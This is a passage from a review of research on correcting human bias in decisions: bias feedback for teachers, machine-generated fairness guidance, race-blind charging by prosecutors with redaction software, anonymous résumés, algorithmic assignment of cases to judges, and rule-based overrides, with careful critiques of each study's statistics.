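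The experiment covered 533 teachers in 65 schools. The teachers took an IAT that paired immigrant and native names with words such as "smart" and "lazy", and about two-thirds of them showed moderate to severe negative stereotypes of immigrants. The researchers offered teachers their results by email, shortly before the teachers set end-of-semester grades in half the schools and shortly afterwards in the other half. More than 80% chose to see them. The researchers took the grades from administrative records, and the teachers did not know that anyone would study the grades, so any change is unlikely to reflect a wish to please the researchers.

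On a grading scale of 3 to 10, the gap between native and immigrant pupils was 0.35 points smaller among teachers who received the early offer. Immigrant pupils' grades were about 0.2 points higher and native pupils' about 0.15 points lower. Immigrant pupils were also about 6 percentage points less likely to fail, and native pupils' failure rate did not change.

This is the strongest evidence that telling people about their bias can change real decisions, but the change may have been too large. At the end of the school year, immigrant pupils' grades were only about 0.10 points below those of native pupils with the same test scores. Alesina and colleagues warn against comparing this gap directly with the 0.35-point effect, because teachers grade more harshly in the middle of the year. They converted the effect to about 0.23 points on the end-of-year scale, which is still more than twice the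 measured bias. The 0.10 is uncertain because standardised tests miss some of what teachers legitimately reward, but some teachers probably overcorrected.

An earlier version of the paper supports the same conclusion. Alesina and colleagues (2018) found that stereotypes predicted the grades given by mathematics teachers but not those given by literature teachers, yet all the teachers who learned their IAT results early raised immigrant pupils' grades. They warned that disclosure may also change the behaviour of people who were not acting in a biased way. Teachers learn from an IAT result how strongly they associate immigrants with bad qualities, but not how many points they have been taking off, so the third step of the correction process is missing.

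In a second, online experiment, all 179 teachers received a message about implicit bias in society, and about half also received their own IAT result. Three weeks later, they graded ten short tests, to which the researchers had randomly attached immigrant or native names. On average, receiving the personal result made no difference to the gap in grades between immigrant and native names. But teachers with strong stereotypes, who barely responded to the general message alone, graded tests with immigrant names more generously when they also knew their own result. This effect came mainly from teachers whose result showed more bias than they had predicted, and about 80% of the participants had underestimated their bias.

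The general message may have mostly persuaded teachers who had no bias to correct. Among teachers who received only this message, those with an IAT score of zero, meaning no measured stereotype, gave work with an immigrant name 0.42 points more than work of the same quality with a native name. Those with a score of 1, which indicates a very strong stereotype, treated the names about equally. The experiment had no group without a message, so the least biased teachers may have favoured immigrant names anyway.

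Neither experiment can show whether the effect lasts. In the schools, the comparison group received its own results within two weeks of grading, which ended the comparison.

### Fair Machine Guidance

Yang and colleagues designed Fair Machine Guidance for the steps that awareness of bias doesn't cover. It shows people how they seem to be judging others, how they might judge more fairly, and examples of cases to decide differently.

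The user first judges 100 people from short written profiles with photographs. The system then fits a logistic regression to these judgements, which gives each attribute a weight and sums the weights to get the log-odds of a favourable judgement. Yang and colleagues call this the student model because it represents the learner.

The system next trains a second model, the teacher, on the same 100 judgements, with an added penalty for any gap in decisions between the groups. The teacher is meant to represent how this user would judge if their decisions met demographic parity. The student therefore models the observed decisions, and the teacher models the desired ones. Ravishankar and colleagues also model both, but they fit one pair of models to everyone's records, whereas Yang and colleagues fit a new pair for each user.

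The system then has to choose which profiles to show. It assumes that the user learns from an example in the same way that a logistic regression does:

new weights = w − η·g

Here w stands for the student's current weights, η is the learning rate, which sets how far one example moves them, and g is the gradient, which gives the direction in which the error on that example grows fastest. If the teacher's weights are w\*, the best example is the one that makes

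‖w − η·g − w\*‖²

as small as possible. This is the squared distance between the student's weights after the lesson and the teacher's weights.

To illustrate the rule, suppose a landlord is trying to pick tenants with high incomes. The student model has a constant of −0.5, a weight of 1 on being white and a weight of 1 on having a degree. The teacher model is the same except that its weight on being white is 0, so the squared distance between the two models is 1. The learning rate is 0.5.

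For a white applicant without a degree, the student model gives log-odds of 0.5, or a 62% chance of a "high income" judgement, but the teacher model's prediction is "low income". Learning from this example would reduce both the constant and the weight on being white by 0.31, which would lower the squared distance to 0.57. A white applicant with a degree would be a poor example because both models already predict "high income", and confirming this would raise the weight on being white and increase the squared distance to 1.21. The system would therefore show the landlord the applicant without a degree.

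The system shows the user five examples at a time, all from profiles the user has already judged. Each comes with a message telling the user, for example, that they predicted a low income when the fair prediction was a high one. Beside the examples, the system displays the user's apparent criteria and the fair criteria, with the five most heavily weighted attributes of each in colour. It also shows how often the user has chosen people from each group. After another 20 judgements, the system refits both models, so it doesn't rely entirely on the assumption that people learn according to a formula.

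### What 99 participants did

Yang and colleagues recruited participants through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and gave each one of two tasks. In the income task, participants played a landlord looking for high-income tenants among white and non-white people. In the credit task, they played a loan examiner looking for risky borrowers among men and women. The profiles came from modified versions of the Adult and German Credit datasets. The researchers sampled them so that high earners, or risky borrowers, made up the same share of each group. Participants could therefore select from both groups at the same rate without losing accuracy.

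Of the 459 people who took the first test of 100 profiles, 99 went on to the main experiment. To qualify, they had to favour the privileged group by at least 3 percentage points. The researchers also excluded people whose teacher model was less fair than their own judgements, which could happen because the training method did not always work well.

Of the 99 participants, 49 were randomly assigned to receive Fair Machine Guidance and 50 to receive only bias feedback. The feedback told participants how often they had expected high incomes for white people and for others, for example 25.4% and 12.2% of the time, and reminded them that closer figures were fairer. Everyone went through five rounds of treatment, each followed by 20 judgements, and then took a final test of 100 profiles.

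Many participants in both groups had smaller gaps in the final test, but the group that saw the examples and coloured criteria did not improve significantly more or less than the group that saw two percentages.

The guidance did change how people thought about the task. Before and after the experiment, participants named up to five attributes that mattered most to their judgements. Yang and colleagues measured the change as one minus the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of attributes on both lists divided by the number on either. Someone who named five attributes each time and kept three would score 1 − 3/7, or 0.57. The change was significantly larger with guidance. In written comments, 19 of the 49 people with guidance noticed a bias in a specific criterion, such as education or occupation, compared with three of the 50 without it. People with guidance also became less confident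 that their judgements were fair.

The other group mostly adjusted the numbers. Many simply chose more people from the group they had chosen less often, and 14 of the 50 objected to equal rates. One wrote that a person who can afford to pay should receive a favourable decision whatever their race. People with guidance argued less about the percentages and more about the criteria. Eleven of them rejected the advice, and four more wanted to follow it but could not work out how.

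Some of the advice was hard to defend. One participant questioned why a "fair" judge would expect an applicant from Taiwan to have a high income and one from the United States to have a low one. The model was probably using country of origin as a proxy for race, much as the earlier correction for the Adult data used being a husband as a proxy for gender. Such a rule may close the gap, but people who are supposed to learn from it will want to know why it is fair.

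### Was there any learning?

The experiment compared two treatments and had no untreated group, so it can't show how much of the improvement either treatment caused. Some of the improvement may be regression to the mean, because the researchers chose participants for their extreme scores. People chosen this way usually get a less extreme score next time, since luck helped to produce the first one.

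A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how large the effect could be. About 37% of the profiles in the income task showed white people, and the researchers told participants that 20% of people had high incomes. If someone picks 20 of 100 profiles without regard to race, the rates at which they pick white people and others will still differ by chance, and the standard deviation of this gap is about 8 percentage points. About three in ten such people would favour white profiles by at least 3 points, enough to qualify as biased, and their average gap would be about 10 points. On a second test with new profiles, their average gap would be close to zero even without any teaching.

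Yang and colleagues used the same profiles in both tests, which probably makes the problem smaller. A participant's criteria that happened to favour the white people in this set would favour them again in the final test. But a participant who wavered over close cases would decide some of them differently the second time, and that part of the gap would tend to shrink. An untreated group that took both tests would have shown how much the gap shrank without training.

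Participants could also have closed the gap by counting, without judging any individual more fairly. The researchers told them to choose the same percentage from each group and offered extra pay for meeting accuracy and fairness targets. Both treatments then showed participants their current percentages. Counting may be why the simple feedback worked as well as the guidance.

Counting can also lead people to overcorrect. Yang and colleagues found that most participants compensated by favouring the group they had previously disadvantaged, some of them too much. Participants could see from the guidance which criteria to change, but had to decide for themselves by how much.

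The whole procedure took 47 minutes on average. The training is meant to work after the help is removed, and participants did take the last test without help. But that test came straight after the last lesson, so it is unknown whether they would judge any differently a week later.

### Explanations of a model's bias

A system can show people information about bias beside each case instead of giving them lessons beforehand. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* with 48 Americans, half Black and half white, who decided whether to grant parole to fictional candidates.

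The parole candidates came from records of people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The researchers copied each criminal history across both races and both sexes, so that neither race nor sex predicted who would reoffend, and added photographs. Every participant worked under three conditions, in varying order: deciding alone, seeing an AI recommendation to grant or deny parole, and seeing a recommendation with a fairness explanation. The explanation was a chart showing how strongly the AI was biased, against which racial group, and how much each attribute contributed.

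The researchers simulated the AI. They made its recommendations right exactly half the time and produced the charts with a random number generator. This let them control what participants saw, but it also meant that neither the advice nor the charts could help participants judge a candidate.

Daish and colleagues nevertheless found large improvements. They averaged the gap between each participant's decisions about Black and white candidates, ignoring which group it favored. The average gap was 27.1 percentage points when people decided alone, 18.8 with AI recommendations, and 14.4 when fairness explanations were added. The gap between men and women also fell, although the charts were only about race.

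The trouble is that participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with explanations, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. Someone who tossed a coin for each candidate would have no bias. But with four Black and four white candidates, they might easily deny parole to three of one group and one of the other, a gap of 50 points. Because the study ignored the direction of the gaps, chance gaps in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out.

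The coin-tosser's average gap is easy to work out, although the paper does not do so. For n decisions, half of them about each race, it is

C(n, n/2) / 2ⁿ

where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to pick half of the n candidates. For 8 decisions, this is 70/256, or 27.3 points. The table compares the coin-tosser with the study's participants.

| Condition | Decisions | Coin-tosser's average gap | Reported race gap | Reported sex gap |
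|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27.3 | 27.1 | 22.9 |
| With AI recommendation | 16 | 19.6 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| With fairness explanation | 32 | 14.0 | 14.4 | 11.7 |

The reported race gaps are almost exactly what coin-tossing would produce. Other measures show the same pattern. For example, the study reports average race gaps of 34.4, 26.0 and 19.8 points in the share of reoffenders who received parole, and coin-tossing would produce gaps of 37.5, 27.3 and 19.6.

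Daish and colleagues were aware that the unequal numbers might matter. They write that they ran a simulation with synthetic data before the study and found that the variability from the design was not significant. This is hard to reconcile with the table, since 48 coin-tossers would usually show a statistically significant "improvement" between the first condition and the last. The simulation may have kept the direction of each gap, in which case gaps favouring different groups would cancel out and the average would be about zero however many decisions people made. The paper does not say which measure the simulation used.

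A few participants probably did treat the races differently, since race gaps in the last condition varied more from person to person than chance would explain (a standard deviation of 16.3 points, against about 10.8). But the averages give no reason to believe that the explanations made anyone fairer. Giving people the same number of cases in every condition would have been a simple fix.

The paper also reports that decisions to deny parole became more accurate, from 45% right when people decided alone to 63% with explanations, although overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. The 45% looks odd because half of the candidates reoffended, and anyone who is right about 60% of such a set must be right in more than half of their denials. With only eight decisions each, some participants may have denied parole to nobody, and counting them as 0% would lower the average. If so, this improvement could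 also come from the number of decisions.

The participants partly understood the charts. They correctly identified the amount of bias shown 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. They rated the system as harder to use with the charts than without.

### One tip at a time

Both the guidance and the charts gave people a lot to absorb, and several of Yang's participants could not tell what to prioritise. In *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021) tested whether a single sentence of advice could improve people's decisions. They studied performance, not fairness, but their method also starts from the gap between what people do and what they ideally would do.

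Participants managed a virtual kitchen that had to make four burgers as quickly as possible. At each moment, they decided whether each of three workers should chop, cook, plate or wait for a more suitable job. The researchers could compute the best way to play and had records of how earlier participants had played.

In Bastani and colleagues' method, a tip is a rule of the form "if this condition holds, take this action". To score a tip, the algorithm goes through the recorded games and, wherever the tip applies, replaces the player's action with the recommended one. It rates each action by Q\*, the total result a player could expect from taking that action and then playing perfectly. The best tip has the highest total rating per game, averaged over the recorded games. This scoring assumes that a tip would not greatly change which situations players meet, and they found that tips mostly did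 not.

Using Q\* makes the algorithm focus on mistakes that matter. For comparison, the researchers derived a second tip by trying to match the best player's most frequent actions, regardless of their consequences. They took a third tip from a vote among experienced players, and gave a fourth group no tip.

In the easier version of the game, which 1,317 people played, the algorithm's tip was that the chef should never plate. People who saw the tip needed 22.5 steps on average in the last round, when the minimum was 20. Of these people, 35% reached the minimum, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups.

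The harder version, with 1,011 players, removed the chef after two rounds. The algorithm's tip was now "Server should cook twice". This sounded wrong to people who had just learned that the server was a slow cook, and they followed it less readily than the experienced players' advice that the server should cook once. Yet 19% of those who saw the algorithm's tip reached the best possible result in the last round, compared with less than 1% in every other group. The tip based on frequent actions, "Sous-chef should plate twice", led to worse performance than no tip.

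That last result shows that the most common difference between observed and desired decisions may not be the one worth giving advice about. It is encouraging that, as players gained experience, they followed the tips more often and also found improvements that were not in the tips.

Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021), in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, had similar success with flowcharts. Their participants chose a route through a tree of hidden rewards and could pay a dollar for each reward they looked at. An algorithm worked out a good strategy and reduced it to a flowchart of a few yes-or-no questions. For one type of tree, the advice was to look only at the farthest rewards and to stop after finding the largest possible one. People with a flowchart planned better than people who had trained with feedback on their mistakes.

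These experiments show that people can use a short rule found by a machine, but not that they keep using it once it is no longer shown. Players saw Bastani's tips in every test round, and people could consult Skirzyński's flowcharts while planning. Yang and colleagues describe a study that comes closer to teaching. Participants judged how healthy foods were, and they learned when they saw only the reasons for an answer and had to reach the answer themselves. The reasons came from the researchers, though, not from a working AI system.

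Applying the method to fairness would also require a substitute for Q\*. In the kitchen, every action has a known effect on the finishing time, and everyone agrees that faster is better. A housing agency would have to estimate what happens to families it has never helped, and decide how much a smaller gap matters compared with its other aims. A tip such as "give more weight to how long the family has been waiting" would be easy to learn, but whether it was good advice would depend on those estimates and that decision.

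## Changing the process around the decision-maker

It is still unclear whether people who learn to judge more fairly keep doing so after the teaching stops. A third approach changes what officials see or which cases they decide, instead of trying to change how they think. A prosecutor who can't tell a suspect's race can't treat suspects differently because of it, whatever the prosecutor believes. Nobody has to find out who is biased, and the change stays in place when staff leave.

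Some of these changes take more discretion away from officials than others. If an office hides information from officials, the same people still decide every case. If a computer assigns the cases, officials still rule freely but don't choose which cases they get. The most intrusive change replaces some of their decisions with written rules.

### Hiding race from prosecutors

After an arrest, a prosecutor decides whether to charge the suspect, based largely on a written police report. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that hides race in these reports, and a pilot of it in a large American district attorney's office.

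A name or a street can reveal almost as much about a person's race as the word "Black", so the program hides five kinds of information: explicit mentions of race, some physical details such as hair and eye colour, people's names, locations, and the names of police officers, since a prosecutor may remember where an officer works. It finds many of these with search patterns. For example, it has a list of every street in the area, but hides "Main" only after a house number or before a word like "Street". It hides the colour in "Black male" but keeps it in "black jacket". To find people's names, it combines the report's own list of people with named entity recognition, a technique that picks out names in ordinary text.

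The program replaces each name with a label such as "Victim 1" and uses the same label throughout the case, because black bars would leave the prosecutor unable to tell who hit whom in some reports. In 30 reports that a researcher also redacted by hand, the program hid 97% of what it should have, and 93% of what it hid was correctly hidden.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues then tested how well a reader could still guess whether a case involved a Black suspect. They measured this with the AUC, the chance that a guesser shown one case with a Black suspect and one without correctly picks which is which. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect guessing gives 1.

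| Guesser | Information | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Alleged crime only | 0.63 |
| Researcher, one case at a time | Redacted report | 0.65 |
| Researcher, comparing pairs | Redacted report | 0.70 |
| Model | Redacted report | 0.75 |
| Model | Everything except race itself | 0.92 |

A prosecutor has to know the alleged crime, so redaction could lower the score to roughly 0.63 at best. The researcher scored only a little higher than that. But the model scored 0.75, so some clues remain in the text, and a prosecutor with years of experience might notice more of them than the researcher did.

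The program can't hide race in photographs or video, so prosecutors in the pilot reviewed each case twice. They first read the redacted report and recorded whether they would charge, probably charge, probably discharge or discharge the suspect. A day or two later, the same prosecutor saw all the evidence and made the real decision. Anyone who changed their mind had to explain why in writing.

The blind decision was therefore not binding, and prosecutors reversed it in 35% of 416 cases, dropping 95 that they had first meant to charge and charging 49 that they had first meant to drop. New evidence may explain most of these reversals, but prosecutors learned the suspect's race at the same time, so the two effects can't be separated. The written explanation is the only safeguard at this stage, but a prosecutor with an unconscious bias would sincerely give a reason other than race.

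Prosecutors charged 57% of the suspects whose cases had a blind review and 52% of the others. After adjusting for differences between the cases, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found no significant effect. They had expected this, because six years of earlier records showed little sign that the office treated similar suspects differently by race.

The pilot was too small to rule out either a useful or a harmful effect. In the adjusted results for cases without redaction, the odds of a charge were 1.2 times as high for Black suspects as for white suspects (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.5). Redaction multiplied that ratio by an estimated 0.7 (0.4 to 1.3). For Hispanic suspects, the estimate was in the opposite direction, at 1.5 (0.8 to 2.8). Assignment was also not fully random, because supervisors could move cases and prosecutors could skip the blind review.

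Prosecutors were harsher in the blind stage, when they favoured charging in 68% of cases. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that suspects without names may arouse less sympathy, or that prosecutors expected the full file to contain more incriminating evidence than it did. Prosecutors may also have marked doubtful cases as "probably charge" to avoid having to justify a later switch from dropping a case to charging it.

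### California's race-blind charging law

California's legislature unanimously passed a law based on these pilots, *Assembly Bill No. 2778* (2022), which required every prosecutor's office in the state to adopt race-blind charging by January 2025. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Race-Blind Charging Guidelines for Prosecutors* (2024) sets out the same two stages as the pilot. Staff who have no part in the charging decision must redact the reports, by hand or with software the office has validated. In the blind stage, a prosecutor decides only whether to file any charges. The same prosecutor then reviews the full file and chooses the charges. Offices must also record the results and make the data available for research.

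The law exempts many serious cases. The San Bernardino County District Attorney, for instance, excludes homicide, domestic violence, sex crimes, gang crime, financial crime and any case with video of the physical confrontation. These exemptions may matter less than they seem to. Chohlas-Wood told Poggio (*Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif*, 2025) that prosecutors already think carefully about crimes like murder, and that blinding is more useful for decisions they make casually.

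Adoption has been uneven because the state provided no money for it. San Francisco's district attorney said her office needed another $1.4 million and about seven more staff before it could start. Offices also told the program's developers that blind review added about 20% to the time spent on a case, though Poggio calls these reports anecdotal. For *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) asked all 58 counties for their records in early 2025. Twenty-nine used the researchers' free program, bc2, and 17 used something else. Five said they were not complying, and seven did not reply.

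The older program needed a list of local streets and other adjustments for each area, which would be impractical for California's roughly 600 police agencies. The new program uses a large language model. It extracts the text from a police report, finds the narrative, hides clues to race, and rejects the result if the model has changed much else. Prosecutors used it to review at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

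Walia and colleagues tested bc2 on 1,067 police reports from across the country. In 3.3% of them, it missed at least one item that the law requires offices to hide, such as a name or a mention of race. Even one missed name in a 10,000-word report counted as a failure. The first version had missed abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black male, and left at least one clue of any kind in 30.0% of reports. After the researchers corrected the program, that share fell to 6.7%, though this may slightly understate the error rate because they measured the improvement on the same reports they had used to find the errors.

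Offices that fully comply with the law still leave many clues to race, because it does not require them to hide locations. Walia and colleagues had a language model score the clues in 1,445 reports, then used the scores to predict whether the arrested person was white. Within a county, the AUC was 0.821 with all the clues and 0.702 without those that the law covers. It fell to 0.627 once the locations, hairstyles and eye colours that bc2 also hides were removed too. With only the basic facts that a prosecutor has to know, it was 0.529. Relative to that baseline, the law's minimum removes about 41% of the clues' predictive value, and bc2 removes about two-thirds. These estimates are rough, and an experienced local prosecutor may be better or worse at guessing race than a language model.

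Even with perfect redaction, people can still guess a suspect's group from who usually gets arrested. Walia and colleagues point out that where most suspects belong to a disadvantaged group, prosecutors may assume that every suspect does. If they are biased against that group, they might then treat everyone too harshly, which would close the gap between groups without helping anyone.

There is little evidence so far on whether the law has changed charging decisions. Yolo County, which adopted blind charging in 2021, found no statistically significant difference in charging by race. That is good news about the county's prosecutors, but without a comparison with unredacted cases, we can't tell whether blinding made a difference.

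Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) registered a randomised trial, again under the title *Blind Justice*, that should give a better answer. They planned to assign about 49,000 cases in five offices to blind or ordinary review, mainly to test whether blind review shrinks the difference in charging rates between Black or Hispanic suspects and everyone else. If the usual difference is 2.75 percentage points and blinding removes 90% of it, the trial has about an 81% chance of detecting the change, but it could easily miss a smaller effect. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the trial had recently ended, but they did not give its results.

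The trial will also test for harm, such as higher charging rates if prosecutors feel less empathy for people whose names are hidden. In *Could AI Help Make Prosecutors' Decisions Race-Blind?*, an interview with Arnold Ventures, a foundation that supports the trial, Chohlas-Wood said his "nightmare scenario" was a well-meant policy that makes things worse. This has already happened with job applications in France.

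### Why anonymous résumés hurt minority candidates

The French public employment service ran an experiment in which it randomly sent firms that chose to take part either ordinary résumés or résumés with the names removed. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015), in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, found that these firms were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates when the résumés were anonymous.

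One explanation is that firms chose whether to join. Employers who wanted to avoid minority candidates had a good reason to refuse, so the firms that joined probably already treated these candidates fairly or even favoured them. Hiding names from such firms could take away any advantage minority candidates had, but there was little discrimination to prevent.

The second explanation is that recruiters judge the same bad sign differently depending on who the candidate is. A recruiter may hold a long period of unemployment against most candidates but forgive it in a minority candidate, knowing that discrimination makes jobs harder to find. The recruiter can't make this allowance when the name is removed from the résumé.

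An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 10% of candidates belong to a minority, and 60% of minority candidates have a gap in their work history, compared with 20% of the rest. A recruiter interviews 20% of all candidates without a gap. Among those with a gap, the recruiter interviews 15% of minority candidates and 5% of the others. Both groups then have a 17% interview rate. Without names, the recruiter has to treat every gap alike. A quarter of the candidates with gaps belong to the minority, so if the recruiter interviews the same total number of candidates with gaps as before, the rate for both groups of them is 7.5%. The minority's overall interview rate falls to 12.5%, and everyone else's rises to 17.5%.

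Anonymity sometimes helps. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite research in which blind auditions helped women join orchestras and anonymous résumés led to more interviews for women and minorities. They also cite evidence that the benefit disappears at the interview, when the employer meets the candidate. The effect seems to depend on how people used the information before it was hidden. Blinding removes favourable treatment as well as unfavourable treatment, so an office that doesn't know which is more common can't predict the result.

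Some prosecutors appear to favour disadvantaged defendants. Shaffer (2023), in *Prosecutors, Race, and the Criminal Pipeline*, studied how much a criminal record increased the chance of prison in North Carolina between 2010 and 2019, and found that some prosecutors used their discretion to reduce racial disparities. According to Tambornino's summary in *Justice without Sight?* (2025), prosecutors who blamed racial disparities on racial bias had lower prison rates for Black defendants with criminal records than for white defendants who looked similar on paper.

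A criminal record can work much like the gap in a résumé. If the police stop Black people more readily, a Black defendant may have a longer record than a white defendant who behaved in the same way. A prosecutor who knows the defendant's race can allow for this, but a blinded one can't and so passes the earlier bias on. Shaffer therefore warns that race-blind charging could widen disparities. Brendon Woods, the chief public defender in Alameda County, raised a related objection, telling Poggio that the cases that reach prosecutors already come from heavily policed neighbourhoods and that redaction doesn't change that.

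Shaffer's evidence is about prison rates and may not apply to the earlier decision to charge. Prosecutors in California also learn the suspect's race at the second stage, so they can still make an allowance for it then. But they would have to put their reason in writing, and few are likely to write that they dropped a case because of the suspect's race.

The self-selection problem also affects the American trial. Chohlas-Wood told Arnold Ventures that prosecutors are often wary of research on their decisions. The offices that agreed to take part may be less biased than those that would have refused. If so, the trial would underestimate the effect blinding could have elsewhere.

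Blinding also doesn't help an agency that wants equal outcomes, because officials who don't know who belongs to the protected group can't give its members an advantage to offset landlords' reluctance to rent to them.

### Matching cases to judges

Another option is to leave the files unchanged and choose who reads them. Officials in the same office can differ a lot. Harrington and Shaffer (2026) used the nearly random assignment of cases within North Carolina prosecutors' offices to estimate each prosecutor's effect on the racial gap in incarceration. A prosecutor one standard deviation below the average reduced the gap by 1.3 percentage points, or roughly 40%. Black prosecutors and Democrats reduced it on average, but most of the variation was between prosecutors of the same race and party.

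Courts usually assign cases to judges at random. *Enhancing the Accuracy and Fairness of Human Decision Making* (Valera, Singla and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2018) proposes an algorithm that instead uses differences between judges to send each case to one who is likely to decide it well.

In the model, every judge correctly estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, p, and detains anyone whose risk reaches the judge's own cut-off. More lenient judges have higher cut-offs, and a biased judge has different cut-offs for different groups. The right cut-off, c, reflects how bad detention is compared with the crime it prevents. Detaining a defendant is worth p − c, which is negative when p is below c, and releasing one is worth zero.

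Suppose c is 0.5 and two defendants have risks of 0.4 and 0.6. One judge detains anyone at or above 0.3, and the other detains only people at or above 0.7. If the strict judge gets the low-risk defendant, both rulings are wrong. The strict judge detains someone who should go free, a loss of 0.1, and the lenient judge releases the high-risk defendant. If they swap cases, both rulings are right, although neither judge's threshold has changed. The strict judge detains the high-risk defendant, a gain of 0.1, and the lenient judge releases the low-risk one.

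With more judges and cases, this becomes a standard problem called maximum weighted bipartite matching. The computer scores every possible pairing of a judge and a defendant by the value of the ruling that judge would make, then chooses the set of pairings with the highest total. Each defendant gets one judge, and no judge gets two defendants in the same round. Computers can solve this exactly and quickly.

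To add fairness, Valera and colleagues limit how many people in each group the judges may release. They first work out how many releases the best fair rule would produce. If that rule would release 6 of 10 protected defendants, and the permitted deviation is 10%, the chosen judges must release between 5 and 7. The same kind of limit applies to the other group. These limits make the problem harder to solve, and the fast algorithm they use guarantees only half of the best possible value.

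The court won't know the judges' cut-offs in advance, so the algorithm learns them from rulings. If a judge releases a defendant from the protected group with a risk of 0.4 and detains another with a risk of 0.6, the judge's cut-off for that group must lie between the two, and each further ruling can narrow the range.

Using the best guess within that range can make a mistake permanent. If the computer wrongly estimates that a judge is too lenient, it may never send that judge a case, and so never get the data to correct the estimate. Valera and colleagues prove that the total loss from such mistakes can keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds. They instead use posterior sampling, which picks a random value from each judge's plausible range, favouring likelier values, and assigns the cases as if these values were correct. A judge whose cut-off is uncertain will get a high value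 in some rounds and a low one in others, and so will receive a variety of cases. The total loss then grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so after four times as many rounds the average loss per round is about half as large.

For a realistic test, the researchers used records of people in Broward County, Florida, whose risk a court had assessed with a program called COMPAS. The records did not identify the judges, so the researchers invented some. In each of 197 rounds, the algorithm assigned 20 defendants to judges from a pool of 60. The rulings were more accurate and more equal between Black and white defendants than with random assignment, even when the algorithm had to learn the judges' cut-offs. The algorithm could also keep to the fairness limits when half the judges were biased, with cut-offs that differed by 20% between Black and white defendants.

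This last result is possible because a biased judge still decides some cases as an unbiased one would. Suppose a judge detains white defendants at a risk of 0.5 or more but Black defendants at 0.4 or more. An unbiased colleague who uses 0.5 for everyone would disagree with this judge only about Black defendants whose risk is at least 0.4 but below 0.5. The algorithm only has to assign those defendants to other judges. That is easy with three judges per defendant, since 40 of the 60 judges have no case in any given round. The method's fairness guarantee assumes at least two judges per defendant, including enough lenient and strict ones, and few courts have that many to spare.

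The assumption that all judges estimate risk equally well is harder to defend. Real judges disagree about what makes a defendant dangerous, and the Houston magistrates seemed to follow different rules rather than one rule with different cut-offs. Valera and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that they treat the cut-offs as fixed. A judge who started to see only high-risk defendants might well become stricter or more lenient.

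If the computer can accurately predict how each judge will rule, it also chooses the ruling when it chooses the judge. In a test on invented data with known cut-offs, the selected judges performed almost as well as the ideal rule, because the computer could nearly always find a judge who would give the desired ruling. Each judge still rules freely, but a defendant could reasonably object that the court picked the judge for the result and took the defendant's race into account in doing so. Random assignment prevents this, and it also helps researchers deal with selective labels.

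### Rules that take over some decisions

*Augmented Fairness* (Wang and Saar-Tsechansky, 2020) openly takes some decisions away from the person. Its method, AuFair, finds types of cases in which the person's decisions seem biased and applies a few short rules to decide those cases. The person decides the rest.

An AuFair model has two lists of rules. A case that fits any rule on the first list gets a favourable decision. A case that fits only rules on the second list gets an unfavourable one. A case that fits no rule goes to the person. The method needs nothing from the person except a record of past decisions.

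The algorithm first collects possible rules by rule mining, which means searching the records for combinations of attributes that often occur together, such as "divorced and left education after high school". Wang and Saar-Tsechansky considered only combinations of up to three conditions that appeared in at least 5% of the records. The limit of three keeps the rules short enough for an expert to read and approve, and the 5% minimum avoids rules based on a handful of unusual people.

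It then has to choose which set of rules to use. Each set gets two scores, one for error and one for bias. Error is the share of wrong decisions. Bias is the difference between the groups' true positive rates, so a bias of zero means equal opportunity.

The two aims often conflict, so the algorithm searches for a range of good compromises. It discards a set of rules as "dominated" if another set is at least as good on both scores and better on one. For example, a set with an error of 0.17 and a bias of 0.04 dominates one with 0.18 and 0.10, but not one with 0.16 and 0.18, which is more accurate though less fair.

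There are too many possible sets to try them all, so Wang and Saar-Tsechansky use a genetic algorithm. It starts with random sets of rules and combines pairs of good ones, giving each rule an even chance of passing to the new set. It then drops a few rules at random and adds others. It scores the resulting sets, keeps the best, with a preference for those unlike the rest, and repeats the process. The user receives a menu of sets in which less bias always comes with less accuracy, and chooses how much accuracy to give up.

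Both scores depend on knowing the right decisions, but past records show only what the person decided. AuFair therefore starts with no gold-standard labels and buys a limited number, for example by paying a panel of experts to review old cases. To spend this budget where uncertainty is greatest, it draws ten random samples of the records and calculates, for each rule, the share of favourable cases among those that fit the rule. Cases are more likely to go to the experts if they fit a rule whose share varies a lot from sample to sample.

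In the experiments, labels for 10% of the cases worked about as well as labels for all of them, and even 1% gave useful results. These percentages make the method look a little better than it is, because the datasets were large. In the Adult census records, 1% is still a few hundred labels, but an agency with 1,000 past cases would have only ten.

Wang and Saar-Tsechansky give an example of the rules for Adult, with sex as the protected attribute and a high income as the favourable decision:

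- A wife with at least ten years of education, in any degree category except "some college", counts as a high earner.
- Someone with a PhD and at least 13 years of education also counts as a high earner.
- Anyone else who is divorced and whose highest qualification is from high school counts as a low earner.
- The original decision-maker judges everyone else.

Without these rules, the decision-maker recognised high earners of one sex 18 percentage points more often than those of the other. The rules cut this bias to 4 points and raised the error rate only from 16% to 17%, or about ten more mistakes per 1,000 people.

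The rule about wives probably accounts for most of the improvement. It resembles the earlier correction that marked down husbands in the same dataset, but it raises women's results and leaves men's unchanged. A group's average can improve this way without fairer treatment for everyone in the group. An unmarried woman with a high income and no PhD gains nothing from these rules, while some wives with low incomes now count as high earners.

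In these experiments, a Lasso model stood in for the human decision-maker. The researchers had trained this model, a type of regression that ignores attributes of little use, on the correct answers. It had no private information for a rule to discard, so overriding a caseworker who has met the family could do more damage than the experiments suggest.

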